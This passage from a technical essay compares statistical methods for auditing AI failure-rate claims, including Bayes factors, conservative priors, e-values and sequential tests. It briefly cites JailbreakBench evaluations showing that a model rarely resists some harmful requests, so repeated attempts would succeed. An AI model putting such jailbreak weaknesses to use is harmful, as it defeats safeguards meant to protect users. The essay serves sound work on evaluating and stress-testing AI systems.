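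In the million-trial audit, the Bayesian can point out that the observed rate is 0.1086%, which for most purposes is 0.1%. Evans similarly objects that a p-value ignores how large a difference matters, so in a large enough sample it can count against a hypothesis that is true for all practical purposes. Mayo replies that putting a lump of prior probability on the null hypothesis makes the Bayesian test likely, or even certain, to miss small departures from that hypothesis. In her view, such a test hardly puts the null hypothesis at risk of falsification.

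Sources disagree about whether the effect disappears when a claim covers a range of rates, as the developer's does. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) suggests avoiding the effect by replacing the single value with an interval, so that one prior can cover both hypotheses. But *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) notes that spreading the lump of prior probability over a small interval makes no material difference, and Wagenmakers and Ly also deny that the effect needs a lump on a single point.

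The audit suggests that the answer depends mainly on whether the claim gets more prior probability than its width warrants. With one uniform prior over all rates, the posterior probability of "at most 0.1%" after the million trials is about 0.34%, nearly the same as the p-value. If the claim instead starts with half the probability, the Bayes factor favours it by about 3.4, although result A counted against it by 1.7. The effect remains but no longer grows without limit, because at this p-value the factor stays below 4 however many trials the auditor runs. An auditor who starts from even odds "to be fair" therefore gives the developer a real advantage.

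### Can a Bayesian test be severe?

Van Dongen and colleagues criticise Mayo's theory for giving no credit to risky predictions, and they propose a Bayesian substitute. In their account, severity depends on the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. A severe test compares hypotheses that make specific and sharply different predictions, so it can be expected to produce strong evidence one way or the other. They measure severity by the average absolute value of the log Bayes factor over all the results the test might produce.

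Van Dongen and colleagues imagine a trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder. Under a vague hypothesis, treatment A works for at most half of patients and B for at least half. Under a specific one, A works for 20% to 30% of patients and B for 70% to 80%. They compare each hypothesis with a model that allows any pair of success rates. When A works for exactly a quarter of patients and B for three quarters, the Bayes factors are as follows.

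| Patients per treatment | Vague hypothesis | Specific hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 16.5 |

The specific hypothesis gets more support from 8 patients than the vague one gets from 40. The vague hypothesis covers a quarter of the possible pairs, so no amount of data could give it a Bayes factor above 4 over the wider model. The specific one covers a hundredth of them, so its maximum is 100. But its Bayes factor also falls towards zero quickly if the results are outside the predicted range.

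This reward for boldness is a problem for safety claims because it can favor a claim that has been less severely tested. Suppose that after result B the developer replaces "at most 0.1%" with "at most 0.01%". The Bayes factor, compared with a uniform prior over all rates, rises from about 630 to about 950. The severity falls from 0.63 to 0.095, because a system that fails once in 10,000 tasks will get through 1,000 trials without a failure 90% of the time. The posterior probabilities under the uniform prior, 63% and 9.5%, practically match the severities. So the objection is to grading a claim by its Bayes factor alone, not to Bayesian reasoning in general.

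Van Dongen and colleagues also want to control errors. Before collecting data, researchers can choose how large a Bayes factor will count as evidence and calculate how often the test would mislead them. In one example, when there is a moderate effect, a comparison of two groups of 36 people has a 9.6% chance of producing evidence for no effect and a 55% chance of being inconclusive. They conclude that a Bayesian has evidence for a claim if the Bayes factor is high enough and the probability of misleading evidence for it was low.

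Mayo thinks they cannot consistently require both. They accept that once the data are in, the Bayes factor is the same however severe the test was, as the likelihood principle implies. So the probability of misleading evidence can affect how they plan a test, but not what they conclude from its data. She also notes that they calculate this probability for one chosen competing hypothesis, not for every way the claim could be false.

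Mayo's objection seems decisive against treating the Bayes factor as a complete report. Suppose an auditor rejects the claim that a system's failure rate is at most 0.1% whenever the Bayes factor against it reaches 10. If the claim's denial covers failure rates up to 1%, rejection takes four failures, and a system with a rate of 0.5% passes the audit 26% of the time. If the denial covers rates up to 100%, rejection takes six failures, and the same system passes 62% of the time. A reader who knows only that the auditor required a Bayes factor of 10 cannot tell which of these tests the auditor ran.

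But this is an argument for publishing the error rates, and Bayesians can do that. Mayo reports that regulators already use simulations to calculate type I error probabilities for some Bayesian clinical trials, and she recommends adding a severity assessment to every Bayes factor.

### Checking predictions without a rival

Some Bayesians also reject models without using a Bayes factor. George Box, and later Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, argued that analysts should use a Bayesian model to predict data and then check whether the real data look like the predictions. If they don't, that counts against the model, even if nobody has proposed a better one. Gelman and Shalizi regarded this as close in spirit to Popper's philosophy.

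For result A, suppose the developer claims that the rate is at most 0.1%, with all the permitted rates equally plausible. The probability of five or more failures in 1,000 trials is then about 0.07%. This is lower than the p-value of 0.36%, which assumes a rate exactly at the limit, because the prior also includes lower rates. The check works only if the prior makes some failure counts improbable. A uniform prior from zero to 100% makes every count from 0 to 1,000 equally probable, so no count would be surprising.

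The psychologist Wolf Vanpaemel makes a similar proposal. He counts a result as inconsistent with a hypothesis if it falls outside the hypothesis's core predictions, such as the most probable 99%. Van Dongen and colleagues object, much as Sober did to significance tests, that a theory "must always be tested against a competitor".

Predictive checks are hard to replace when the statistical model itself may be wrong. Every Bayes factor above assumes that the audit's trials are independent. If all five failures again fall in one of the 200 groups of five near-identical prompts, a predictive check shows that independent trials would produce this pattern in about one in 41 billion audits with five failures, whatever the failure rate. Comparing failure rates would not reveal the problem, because every such comparison assumes independence. The auditor can drop that assumption without first deciding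 why the failures cluster, though looking for clusters requires some suspicion of what might be wrong.

### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems and other safety-critical software have a method for handling disputes about the prior, called conservative Bayesian inference. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed it. An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior distribution, but may be able to defend one or two statements, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Many priors fit such statements, and the method finds the one that gives the claim its lowest posterior probability.

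Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor has some confidence that the car has met an engineering goal, and believes that no car's failure rate can be below some very low floor. They prove that the worst prior consistent with these beliefs puts all its probability on two failure rates. For a car with no fatal accidents, one rate is exactly at the engineering goal and the other is just above the limit, where a violation is hardest to detect.

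Strong prior confidence can greatly reduce the testing required. Zhao and colleagues consider how many miles a car must drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as human drivers. A widely cited RAND Corporation study, using classical statistics, estimated 275 million. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is only 10% confident of this needs 476 million. Classical 95% confidence means that a car less safe than human drivers would pass the test at most 5% of the time, whereas Bayesian 95% confidence means that the assessor believes there is a 95% chance this particular car is as safe as human drivers.

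The same formula works for the developer's limit of 0.1%. Suppose the auditor has some confidence that the true rate is at most 0.01%.

| Prior confidence in "at most 0.01%" | Posterior probability of "at most 0.1%" after result B, in the worst case | Trials without a failure needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 830 |
| 50% | 71% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 21% | 5,710 |

For comparison, a severity of 0.95 requires 2,995 trials without a failure. Good evidence from outside the test, such as thorough verification of a simple safety mechanism, can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed. The benefit depends on that evidence being as good as the auditor thinks.

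A single failure raises the requirement from 830 trials to about 7,660 if the auditor is 90% confident of the stricter rate and sets the floor at one failure in a million. This is because the worst prior now puts 90% of its weight at the floor instead of the engineering goal, and even one failure would be very unlikely at the floor. With a floor of one in a billion, the requirement is about 14,560, because a failure counts more heavily against the system when the floor is lower. It is hard to see how an auditor could justify one floor over the other for a language model.

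*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the theory to the probability that software will handle its next tasks without failing. To show a 99% chance of handling the next 46, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 successes in a row. A conservative assessor who accepts only three facts about the uniform prior needs 46,861. After one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320. With some priors, no number of later successes can make up for a failure. Salako and Muhammad don't consider this excessive, because it shows that the assessor never had grounds for ruling out the unfavourable possibilities.

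Both papers warn that whether a prior is conservative depends on the question. The worst prior for the probability that a system meets its limit is not the worst prior for its expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst case for one question to answer another gives overly optimistic results. They also consider systems that change, as AI models often do. Suppose the old version of the car has driven its 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the strong initial confidence was in the old version.

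The method's caution protects the public from a false safety claim, but it does not help an auditor who wants to refute one. To refute a claim for everyone who shares certain beliefs, the auditor must show that its posterior probability is low even under the most favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. Confidence that the rate is at most 0.01% does not guarantee this, because the remaining probability could all be on rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, which also satisfy the claim. The auditor must also assume some minimum prior probability that the claim is false. If there was at least an even chance that the rate was between 0.2% and 1%, then the claim's posterior probability after result A is at most 8%, however the rest of the prior is distributed. This is a fairly strong refutation, but only for people who already thought rates in that range were at least that likely.

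### Bayesian evaluations of language models

Recent Bayesian work on AI evaluation mostly estimates success rates and seldom tests safety claims. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) criticises the common practice of scoring a language model by whether at least one of several attempts at a problem succeeds, and recommends a posterior distribution for the underlying success rate instead. With a uniform prior and answers that are either right or wrong, this ranks models in the same order as their average accuracy, so the main gain is a measure of uncertainty, which shows when two models are too close to separate.

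*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) is closer to an auditor's concerns. The paper estimates a pass rate for each prompt, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In one run of a benchmark for AI agents, an agent passed 17 of 27 web-search questions, but the most probable number of questions with a true pass rate above 90% was only 6. The method can also choose which prompt to test next, favoring those with the least certain results.

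It also estimates the model's pass rate on its worst prompt, which matters most when a single failure could do serious harm. On JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, there is a 0.9 probability that the model resists at least one request less than 2% of the time. An attacker who repeated such a request would succeed on almost every attempt. This is hard to reconcile with a claim that the model reliably refuses every request in the collection.

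A low posterior probability for a claim about the worst prompt can reflect the prior rather than the test results. Suppose a developer claims that no prompt fails more than 1% of the time, and an auditor tries 100 prompts ten times each and sees no failures. If the auditor gives each prompt an independent uniform prior, each has only a 1% chance of meeting the limit before the test. The claim needs all 100 to meet it, so its prior probability is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. The test results raise that probability by a factor of about 10¹⁰², but the posterior is still only about 1 in 10⁹⁸. A prior that lets the results on one prompt inform expectations about the others would give a more sensible answer.

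## Can a likelihood ratio carry a controlled error rate?

A Bayesian refutation of a safety claim persuades only people who accept the prior. A likelihood ratio between two failure rates needs no prior. If the auditor fixes both rates in advance, a simple limit applies to how often the ratio can be misleading, so the auditor can use it to reject a single claim.

### The 1/k bound

Suppose an auditor decides before testing to compare a failure rate of 0.5% with the developer's limit of 0.1%, and the true rate is 0.1%. The table shows what the auditor might find in 1,000 trials.

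| Failures | Probability at 0.1% | Ratio for 0.5% over 0.1% | Probability × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.09 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 18.4% | 0.46 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 2.3 | 0.140 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 11.5 | 0.176 |
| 5 | 0.30% | 58 | 0.176 |
| 6 or more | 0.06% | 290 or more | 0.384 |

The last column adds up to 1, which is the ratio's expected value when the true rate is 0.1%. The sum is always 1 because the ratio is the probability of a result at 0.5% divided by its probability at 0.1%. Multiplying the ratio by the probability at 0.1% leaves the probability at 0.5%, and the probabilities of all possible results at 0.5% add up to 1.

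The bound follows from Markov's inequality. A ratio is never negative, so if it reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those runs alone would push its expected value above 20 × 5% = 1. In general, the ratio against a true simple hypothesis reaches k with probability at most 1/k. The real probability is often much lower. In this audit, it takes at least five failures for the ratio to reach 20, which happens 0.36% of the time when the failure rate is 0.1%.

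Royall, who knew this bound well, called the chance that the ratio strongly favours the wrong hypothesis the probability of misleading evidence. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (Demortier and Lyons, 2014) explains that he wanted researchers to calculate it for benchmarks such as 8 and 32 when planning an experiment, and to ignore it when reading the results. Baskurt and Strug (2016) follow the same approach in *A composite likelihood ratio approach to the analysis of correlated binary data* and also plan for weak evidence, a ratio that strongly favours neither hypothesis.

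With a benchmark of 32, an audit of 1,000 trials produces misleading evidence only 0.36% of the time if the rate is 0.1%, and 0.67% of the time if it is 0.5%. But the evidence is weak 63% of the time in the first case and 43% in the second, so Royall would advise planning a longer audit. Baskurt and Strug also give Royall's tighter limit for a large sample analyzed only once. The probability of misleading evidence is then at most about 2.1% for a ratio of 8 and 0.4% for a ratio of 32, compared with general limits of 12.5% and 3.1%.

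### Looking after every trial

Unlike the sharper bound, the general bound holds under optional stopping. The auditor can update the ratio after each trial, multiplying it by 5 for a failure and by about 0.996 for a success. At a true rate of 0.1%, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × 0.996, which is 1, so the ratio's expected value after the next trial equals its current value.

Now suppose the auditor stops as soon as the ratio reaches 20, or at trial 10,000 if it never does. The decision to stop uses only past results, so it cannot change the average of what comes next, and the expected ratio at stopping is still 1. By Markov's inequality, the ratio reaches 20 in at most 5% of audits. The same argument works for any maximum number of trials, so the 5% limit also holds for an audit with no maximum. Jean Ville published this result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939.

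The auditor rejects a rate of 0.1% if the second failure comes by trial 57, the third by trial 459, the fourth by trial 861 or the fifth by trial 1,264. Each further failure extends the deadline by about 400 trials. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the chance that the auditor ever rejects it is about 2.9%. This is below 5% because each failure multiplies the ratio by five, so the ratio is usually well past 20 when the auditor rejects. By contrast, someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value against a fixed cutoff will eventually reject even if the true rate is 0.1%.

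The statistician Abraham Wald built a test on this ratio in the 1940s. Zhou and colleagues, who use such ratios in adaptive audits of AI systems, trace them to his sequential probability ratio test. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the auditor rejects the 0.1% claim when the ratio reaches about 19, accepts it when the ratio falls to about 1/19, and otherwise runs another trial. The auditor would accept the claim after 734 trials without a failure. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

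Acceptance here means only that the data fit a rate of 0.1% better than a rate of 0.5%. A system with a rate of 0.2% will often pass, so the developer cannot cite a pass as support for a limit of 0.1%.

### A bet against the developer

Ratios of this kind are e-values. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a non-negative test statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. An e-process is a sequence of e-values, usually one after each trial, whose expected value under the null hypothesis is still at most 1 whenever the investigator decides to stop. The investigator rejects the null hypothesis once the e-process exceeds 1/α, where α is the type I error rate they will tolerate (*A General Framework for E-process Stopping Rules in Best-Arm Identification*, 2026). For an error rate of 5%, the cutoff is 20.

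An e-value can be read as the result of a bet. Suppose the auditor starts with $1, and the developer, who is confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, sells bets that pay 1,000 times the stake if the next task fails. Before each trial, the auditor stakes about 0.4% of the money in hand. The auditor loses the stake if the task succeeds and ends up with five times as much money if it fails. The auditor's money always equals the likelihood ratio for a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 0.1%. If the developer is right, the bets are fair at best, and no rule for when to stop makes them profitable on average. An auditor who turns $1 into $20 has either been lucky, which has at most a one in 20 chance of happening if the developer is right, or has found that the developer's odds are wrong.

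*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies the same guarantee to a deployed model. The null hypothesis might be that a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If the monitor raises an alarm when the e-process reaches c, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/c, no matter when or why monitoring stops.

### Rejecting the whole claim

The developer's claim covers every rate up to 0.1%, but so far the bound applies only to a rate of exactly 0.1%. Mayo writes that the bound would not hold for composite hypotheses, which allow more than one value. She also quotes Birnbaum, who thought likelihoods could control errors only when the unknown quantity has two possible values.

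This is too pessimistic for the developer's claim. The bets pay out only on failures, so the auditor does worse when failures are rarer. If the true rate is 0.05%, the auditor's money is multiplied by 0.998 per trial on average, a loss of about 0.2%. The expected ratio is therefore at most 1 for every rate the claim permits, even if the rate moves between permitted values during the audit. A ratio of 20 rejects the whole claim at the 5% level.

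Result A (five failures in 1,000 trials) gave a ratio of 58 for 0.5% over 0.1%. On Royall's account, this only ranked the two rates. If the auditor named 0.5% before testing, the same 58 is an e-value against "at most 0.1%", and it rejects that claim in a test that rejects true claims at most 5% of the time. The true rate need not be 0.5%, or even close to it. The named rate only sets the size of the bets, and a bad choice reduces the test's power without making false rejections more likely. Result A would have rejected the claim if the auditor had named any rate between about 0.24% and 0.90%. Naming 2% would have given a ratio of 1/62, leaving the auditor with less than two cents of the original dollar.

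An auditor who does not want to depend on one guess can choose several rates and take a weighted average of their likelihood ratios. If the claim is true, the expected value of this average is also at most 1. The Bayes factor of 34 against "exactly 0.1%", from a prior spread evenly over rates up to 1%, is such an average. Because every rate in the prior is above the limit, the Bayes factor is also grounds for rejecting the whole claim, even for people who find the prior unreasonable.

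The larger Bayes factor of 175 against "at most 0.1%" has no such guarantee, because it also averages over the rates the claim permits, and most of those rates make five failures much less likely than 0.1% does. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the expected value of this Bayes factor is well above 1. To reject a composite claim with a controlled error rate, a ratio must be large even against the permitted rate that fits the data best.

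The bets are fair only if, given everything seen so far, the next trial fails with a probability of at most 0.1%. Groups of near-identical prompts break this condition. Once one prompt in a group of five has failed, the other four will probably fail as well, and the auditor wins five bets on what amounts to one event. A ratio of 58 can then easily arise by luck from a system that meets its limit overall. The auditor can avoid this by testing only one randomly chosen prompt from each group.

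### When the rival rate comes from the data

The observed rate in result A is exactly 0.5%, so an auditor who named no rate in advance and used the best-fitting one would also calculate a ratio of 58. But this fitted ratio is a different statistic, and its expected value is about 40 in an audit of 1,000 trials at a true rate of 0.1%. The proof fails here because the numerators no longer come from a single hypothesis. Each possible result's numerator is its probability under its own best-fitting rate, and these probabilities add up to far more than 1.

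This does little harm if the auditor looks only once, at 1,000 trials, since the fitted ratio also needs five failures to reach 20. Repeated looks are a problem because one failure in the first 19 trials takes the fitted ratio past 20, while the ratio for 0.5% can then be at most 5. If the auditor checks the fitted ratio after every trial and the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of a false rejection is about 4.4% by trial 1,000, passes 5% before trial 2,000, and keeps growing towards 100%, though very slowly. Demortier and Lyons quote the statistician I. J. Good's remark that someone sampling until a result is three standard errors from the null hypothesis might need billions of years to be reasonably sure of getting there.

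Fitting the alternative hypothesis to the data is more misleading when there are more alternatives to choose from. The extreme case is the hypothesis that a deck was rigged to produce the card someone has just drawn. In the search through 100 groups of inputs, the auditor chose the group after seeing the failures, and the ratio for the worst group passed 60 in 29% of audits of a safe system. Averaging the ratios over all the groups corrects for this. If no group fails more than 1% of the time, each group's ratio for 5% over 1% has an expected value of at most 1, and so does their average, which makes the average an e-value. In the example it was about 1.05, far below the threshold of 20. A Bayesian who spreads the prior evenly over the groups gets the same figure, but the e-value is valid without that belief, as long as the auditor fixed the weights before the search. With this method, one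 group must fail eight times to reject the claim, compared with seven under the Bonferroni correction.

Sometimes nobody can name a sensible rival hypothesis. *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) solves this by using one part of the data to choose the rival and another part to test the safety claim against it.

1. Divide the trials into two halves.
2. Estimate the failure rate from the first half.
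3. On the second half only, divide the likelihood of that estimate by the likelihood of the permitted rate that fits the second half best.
4. Reject the claim if the ratio is above 20.

The estimate is fixed before the second half begins, so the likelihood ratio of the estimate to the true rate has an expected value of at most 1. Using the best-fitting permitted rate in the denominator cannot make the ratio larger. The test therefore keeps its error rate for any sample size and any statistical model whose likelihoods can be calculated. Wasserman and colleagues were mainly interested in models where the usual likelihood ratio test has no known error rate, such as when testing whether measurements come from one population or a mixture of two.

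The method also works one trial at a time. Before each trial, the auditor updates the estimate using only earlier trials. After the trial, the auditor multiplies the running numerator by the probability that this estimate gave to the result. Wasserman and colleagues credit the idea to a passing suggestion by Wald, which Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund later analysed in depth. Early estimates need care, because if the auditor estimates a failure rate of zero after ten clean trials and the eleventh fails, the numerator becomes zero and stays there.

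### What the guarantee costs

Practitioners complain that these tests too often fail to reject false claims. The next table compares four tests of the claim, each of which uses 1,000 trials and keeps the type I error rate below 5%.

| Rule for rejecting "at most 0.1%" | Chance of rejecting if the rate is 0.1% | Chance of rejecting if the rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more failures, one look | 1.9% | 74% |
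| Ratio for 0.5% reaches 20, one look | 0.36% | 56% |
| Ratio for 0.5% reaches 20, a look after every trial | 2.0% | 68% |
| Estimate from the first 500 trials, test on the other 500 | 0.02% | 18% |

An auditor who is certain to run 1,000 trials and check the results once should count failures in the ordinary way, but one who may want to stop early loses little by using the sequential ratio. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half of the sequential audits will have rejected the claim by about trial 660, and the rest can continue past trial 1,000 without any correction.

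Splitting the data makes the test much less powerful. If the first half of result A contains two failures and the second half three, the ratio is 14. If the first half contains three and the second two, it is 3. No division of the five failures between the halves reaches 20. Wasserman and colleagues suggest swapping the halves and averaging the two ratios, which keeps the guarantee and makes the result depend less on the split. Here the average is only about 9.

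Their simulation shows the same pattern. With 200 observations and a permitted error rate of 10%, the split test almost never rejected a true hypothesis, and it detected a mixture less often than a rival test that uses simulated data to set its cutoff. They say the split test gives up power in exchange for a guarantee, since nobody has proved that the rival test controls its error rate. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) also says it is not obvious whether the split test's power can be competitive.

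*Universal inference for variance components* (2025) recovers some of the lost power by multiplying the cutoff by a random number between 0 and 1. The type I error rate still stays within its limit. With a split ratio of 14, the auditor would have a 72% chance of rejecting the developer's claim. But a developer would probably not accept a verdict that depended on a random number, and an auditor who disliked the first draw could secretly make another.

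For an audit, the best remedy is probably to specify a rival hypothesis. If a developer promises one failure in 1,000 tasks, the auditor can usually ask what failure rate would be unacceptable, and needs that rate anyway to decide how many trials to run.

### How far above the limit?

After a rejection, a severe tester will also ask how large a failure rate the data warrant. An auditor can answer this with e-values by repeating the test for other limits. The ratio for 0.5% over any lower rate is an e-value against the claim that the true rate is no higher than that lower one. For result A, the ratio stays above 20 for limits up to 0.13%, so the auditor can report a failure rate above 0.13%. An ordinary one-sided 95% interval for 1,000 planned trials starts at 0.197%. The ratio against "at most 0.2%" is only 4.9, even though "above 0.2%" passes with a severity of 0.95. An auditor who planned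 1,000 trials should report the ordinary interval. One who stopped when the results looked bad cannot use that interval and should report a rate above 0.13%. If the auditor recalculates the lower limit after each trial, the limits form what Wasserman and colleagues call a confidence sequence, and at least 95% of such sequences never exclude the true rate.

A ratio that stays below 20 is not evidence of safety, just as a failure to reject is not in any other test. To support a system, the auditor has to reverse the ratio, putting the lower failure rate in the numerator so that the ratio grows with each success. After result B (no failures in 1,000 trials), the ratio for a failure rate of 0.1% over one of 0.5% is 55, which is an e-value against every rate of 0.5% or more. The severity analysis supported the same conclusion, that the rate is below 0.5%. The reversed ratio reaches 20 after 747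 trials without a failure, whereas a test with a fixed number of trials needs 598.

### Have error rates come back into the evidence?

A likelihoodist will object that a controlled error rate depends on something other than the evidence. Two auditors could have the same 1,000 transcripts and calculate the same ratio of 58 for the same two rates. If one chose 0.5% beforehand and the other took it from the results, only the first can reject the claim with a controlled error rate, even though their evidence is identical under the likelihood principle.

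The objection is correct, and this method already conforms to half of the likelihoodist's argument. An auditor who planned 1,000 trials and one who planned to stop at the fifth failure both report an e-value of 58, so their stopping plans don't affect the result. E-processes depart from the likelihood principle only in that it matters where the rival hypothesis came from. Royall could also accept the error-rate guarantee as part of his answer to the question of what to do now. Declaring a claim false is an action with consequences for the developer and the public, and an auditor who does it regularly ought to know how often it will be a mistake.

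*On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea of consequences further. Ordinary tests require the investigator to fix the error rate before seeing the data, so a test at the 5% level has to treat p-values of 0.04 and 0.000001 alike. In the paper's example, an epidemiologist instead waits for the p-value, then rejects at the 1% level if it is 0.01 and at the 5% level if it is 0.05. If she is prepared to do this for any p-value up to 0.10, her real error rate is 10%.

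Chugg and colleagues show that good tests which let the investigator choose the level afterwards must be based on e-values. Suppose an auditor learns during the audit that wrongly rejecting the claim would do 50 times as much harm as some baseline. If the auditor rejects only when the e-value is at least 50, the expected harm from false rejections stays within the baseline, even though the cutoff was chosen after the data came in. The 58 from result A meets this cutoff. Limiting the average harm from mistakes is a weaker guarantee than promising that at most one rejection in 50 will be wrong, but it lets an auditor give stronger results more weight.

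Every ordinary test can be written as a bet. Rejecting after four or more failures in 1,000 trials amounts to betting $1 on that outcome, with a return of about $53 if it happens and nothing otherwise. An auditor who wins may reject the developer's claim because the expected return is at most $1 at every failure rate the claim permits. The ratio for a rate named beforehand and the split ratio also meet this condition. The fitted ratio does not, although it has exactly the same value on result A.

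## What have tests with controlled error rates added to audits of AI systems?

A test with a 5% error rate limits either the chance of rejecting a safe system or the chance of accepting an unsafe one, depending on the null hypothesis. Most of the audits described so far use the developer's claim as the null hypothesis. Some recent papers on auditing AI use the opposite claim, and one tests both at once.

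### Which hypothesis should the evidence have to overturn?

Suppose an auditor runs only ten trials. If the null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, a single failure is enough to reject it at the 5% level. But a system that fails 5% of the time, fifty times the limit, has a 60% chance of passing all ten. If the null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at least 0.1%, ten trials cannot reject it even if the system never fails. A test with low power therefore helps the developer under the first null hypothesis and hurts the developer under the second.

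Regulators in other fields have often chosen to presume harm. According to *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?*, a paper on the European Food Safety Authority, a company must reject the hypothesis of no effect to show that a medicine works, but must reject the hypothesis of an effect to show that a food is safe. The European *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* starts the analysis of field studies by assuming that the pesticide does harm, because earlier tests have failed to rule out a risk. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects* gives one reason to presume harm from genetically modified crops too, which is that doing so makes the people who want to show safety responsible for running large, well-replicated experiments.

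A reversed test needs a margin, because no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. Regulators therefore specify a small effect that they would accept, and the company has to show that the real one is smaller. The developer's limit of 0.1% is such a margin, but clearing a system against it takes at least 2,995 trials. An auditor concerned only about rates of 0.5% or more can instead make "at least 0.5%" the null hypothesis. In 1,000 trials, the auditor then clears the system if there are no failures or one, and still rejects the developer's claim if there are four or more, while two or three are inconclusive. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% is cleared 74% of the time.

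Neither choice of null hypothesis accounts for how much worse one mistake is than the other. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) derives a rule for regulators that minimizes the expected loss from mistakes. The regulator compares the hypothesis that an innovation is harmless with the hypothesis that it does some specified harm, and blocks it if the likelihood ratio for harm exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff is the prior odds that the innovation is harmless, multiplied by the loss from wrongly blocking it and divided by the loss from wrongly allowing it.

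The table applies this rule to the developer's system, for an auditor who initially considers failure rates of 0.1% and 0.5% equally likely.

| Cost of wrongly allowing the system, compared with wrongly blocking it | Block if the ratio for 0.5% over 0.1% exceeds | Failures in 1,000 trials that lead to blocking |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10 | 4 or more |
| Equal | 1 | 3 or more |
| 10 times | 0.1 | 2 or more |
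| 100 times | 0.01 | any number, including none |

Result B (no failures in 1,000 trials) favours a failure rate of 0.1% over 0.5% by a factor of 55. To decide whether that is enough evidence to allow the system, the auditor also needs to know how bad each mistake would be. A factor of 55 is plenty if wrongly allowing the system is about as bad as wrongly blocking it. If wrongly allowing it would be a hundred times worse, the developer needs 1,148 trials with no failures.

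Kaivanto doubts that regulators can use the rule for general-purpose AI models, because nobody can credibly quantify how bad a mistake about a system with so many uses would be. A cruder substitute is to fix an error rate and choose the null hypothesis deliberately, which requires the auditor to judge which mistake is worse but not how much worse.

*Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* argues that risk assessment is mainly estimation, and that classifying things as safe or unsafe is no longer a tenable model of it. After one failure in 1,000 trials, an auditor who follows this advice could report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.47%, without choosing a null hypothesis, and leave the decision to others. This is a good way to publish results, but anyone who then accepts only systems with an upper limit below 0.5% is testing the null hypothesis that the failure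 rate is at least 0.5%, perhaps without noticing.

### Betting that some group is failing

Zhou and colleagues start from a common way of testing AI systems, in which practitioners assemble perhaps 10 to 50 cases, choose each new case based on earlier results, and stop when they have seen enough. The safety claim under test, which the paper calls the model's null, is that no sizeable group of inputs scores below a threshold. In the experiments, a sizeable group is at least 5% of all inputs, and the threshold is usually 85%.

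The audit goes one case at a time.

1. The auditor chooses a group that makes up at least 5% of the inputs, using anything learned so far.
2. The auditor draws a random input from that group and marks the system's answer right or wrong.
3. The auditor multiplies a running ratio by the probability of that mark at some accuracy below 85%, divided by its probability at 85%.
4. If the ratio reaches 20, the auditor rejects the claim.

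If the auditor bets on an accuracy of 65%, each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by about 2.3, and each right answer by about 0.76. These multipliers average exactly 1 if the true accuracy is 85%, and less if it is higher. If the claim is true, every group has an accuracy of at least 85%, so the auditor can't profit on average, however the groups are chosen. The running ratio is therefore an e-process, which lets the auditor search across groups and stop at any time without exceeding a 5% error rate.

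In the search through 100 groups of inputs, the auditor chose the worst group after seeing its failures, and the likelihood ratio did not account for the search. Here the auditor has to choose a group before seeing the next answer, and lost bets on other groups leave less money for later bets. But a rejection shows only that some failing group exists. It may not identify the worst group or estimate how badly the system does there, so a developer who wants to fix the problem needs more testing.

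An auditor usually takes a while to find where a system is weak, and the plain likelihood ratio falls sharply in the meantime. After 40 right answers in a row, an auditor who had been betting on 65% accuracy would have about two thousandths of a cent left of the original dollar. Zhou and colleagues suggest two remedies. One, as in universal inference, is to estimate the failing group's accuracy from earlier cases instead of fixing it in advance. The other, borrowed from methods for detecting a change in a stream of data, is to divide the dollar in advance among bets that start at different times, so that some money is still untouched when the auditor finds a weak spot.

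An auditor who knows the groups beforehand can instead test each one separately and merge the results, for example by averaging the ratios. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) notes that the expected duration of merged tests had no explicit bounds, which made it hard to say when one merging rule is better than another.

### What it takes to pass

An auditor who fails to reject the model's null may not have tested the right groups. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second null hypothesis about the auditor. The auditor's null is that, by the end of a budget of m cases, the auditor's strategy will have settled on groups where the system falls below the threshold and will keep choosing such groups. Rejecting this null means the system has passed this particular audit.

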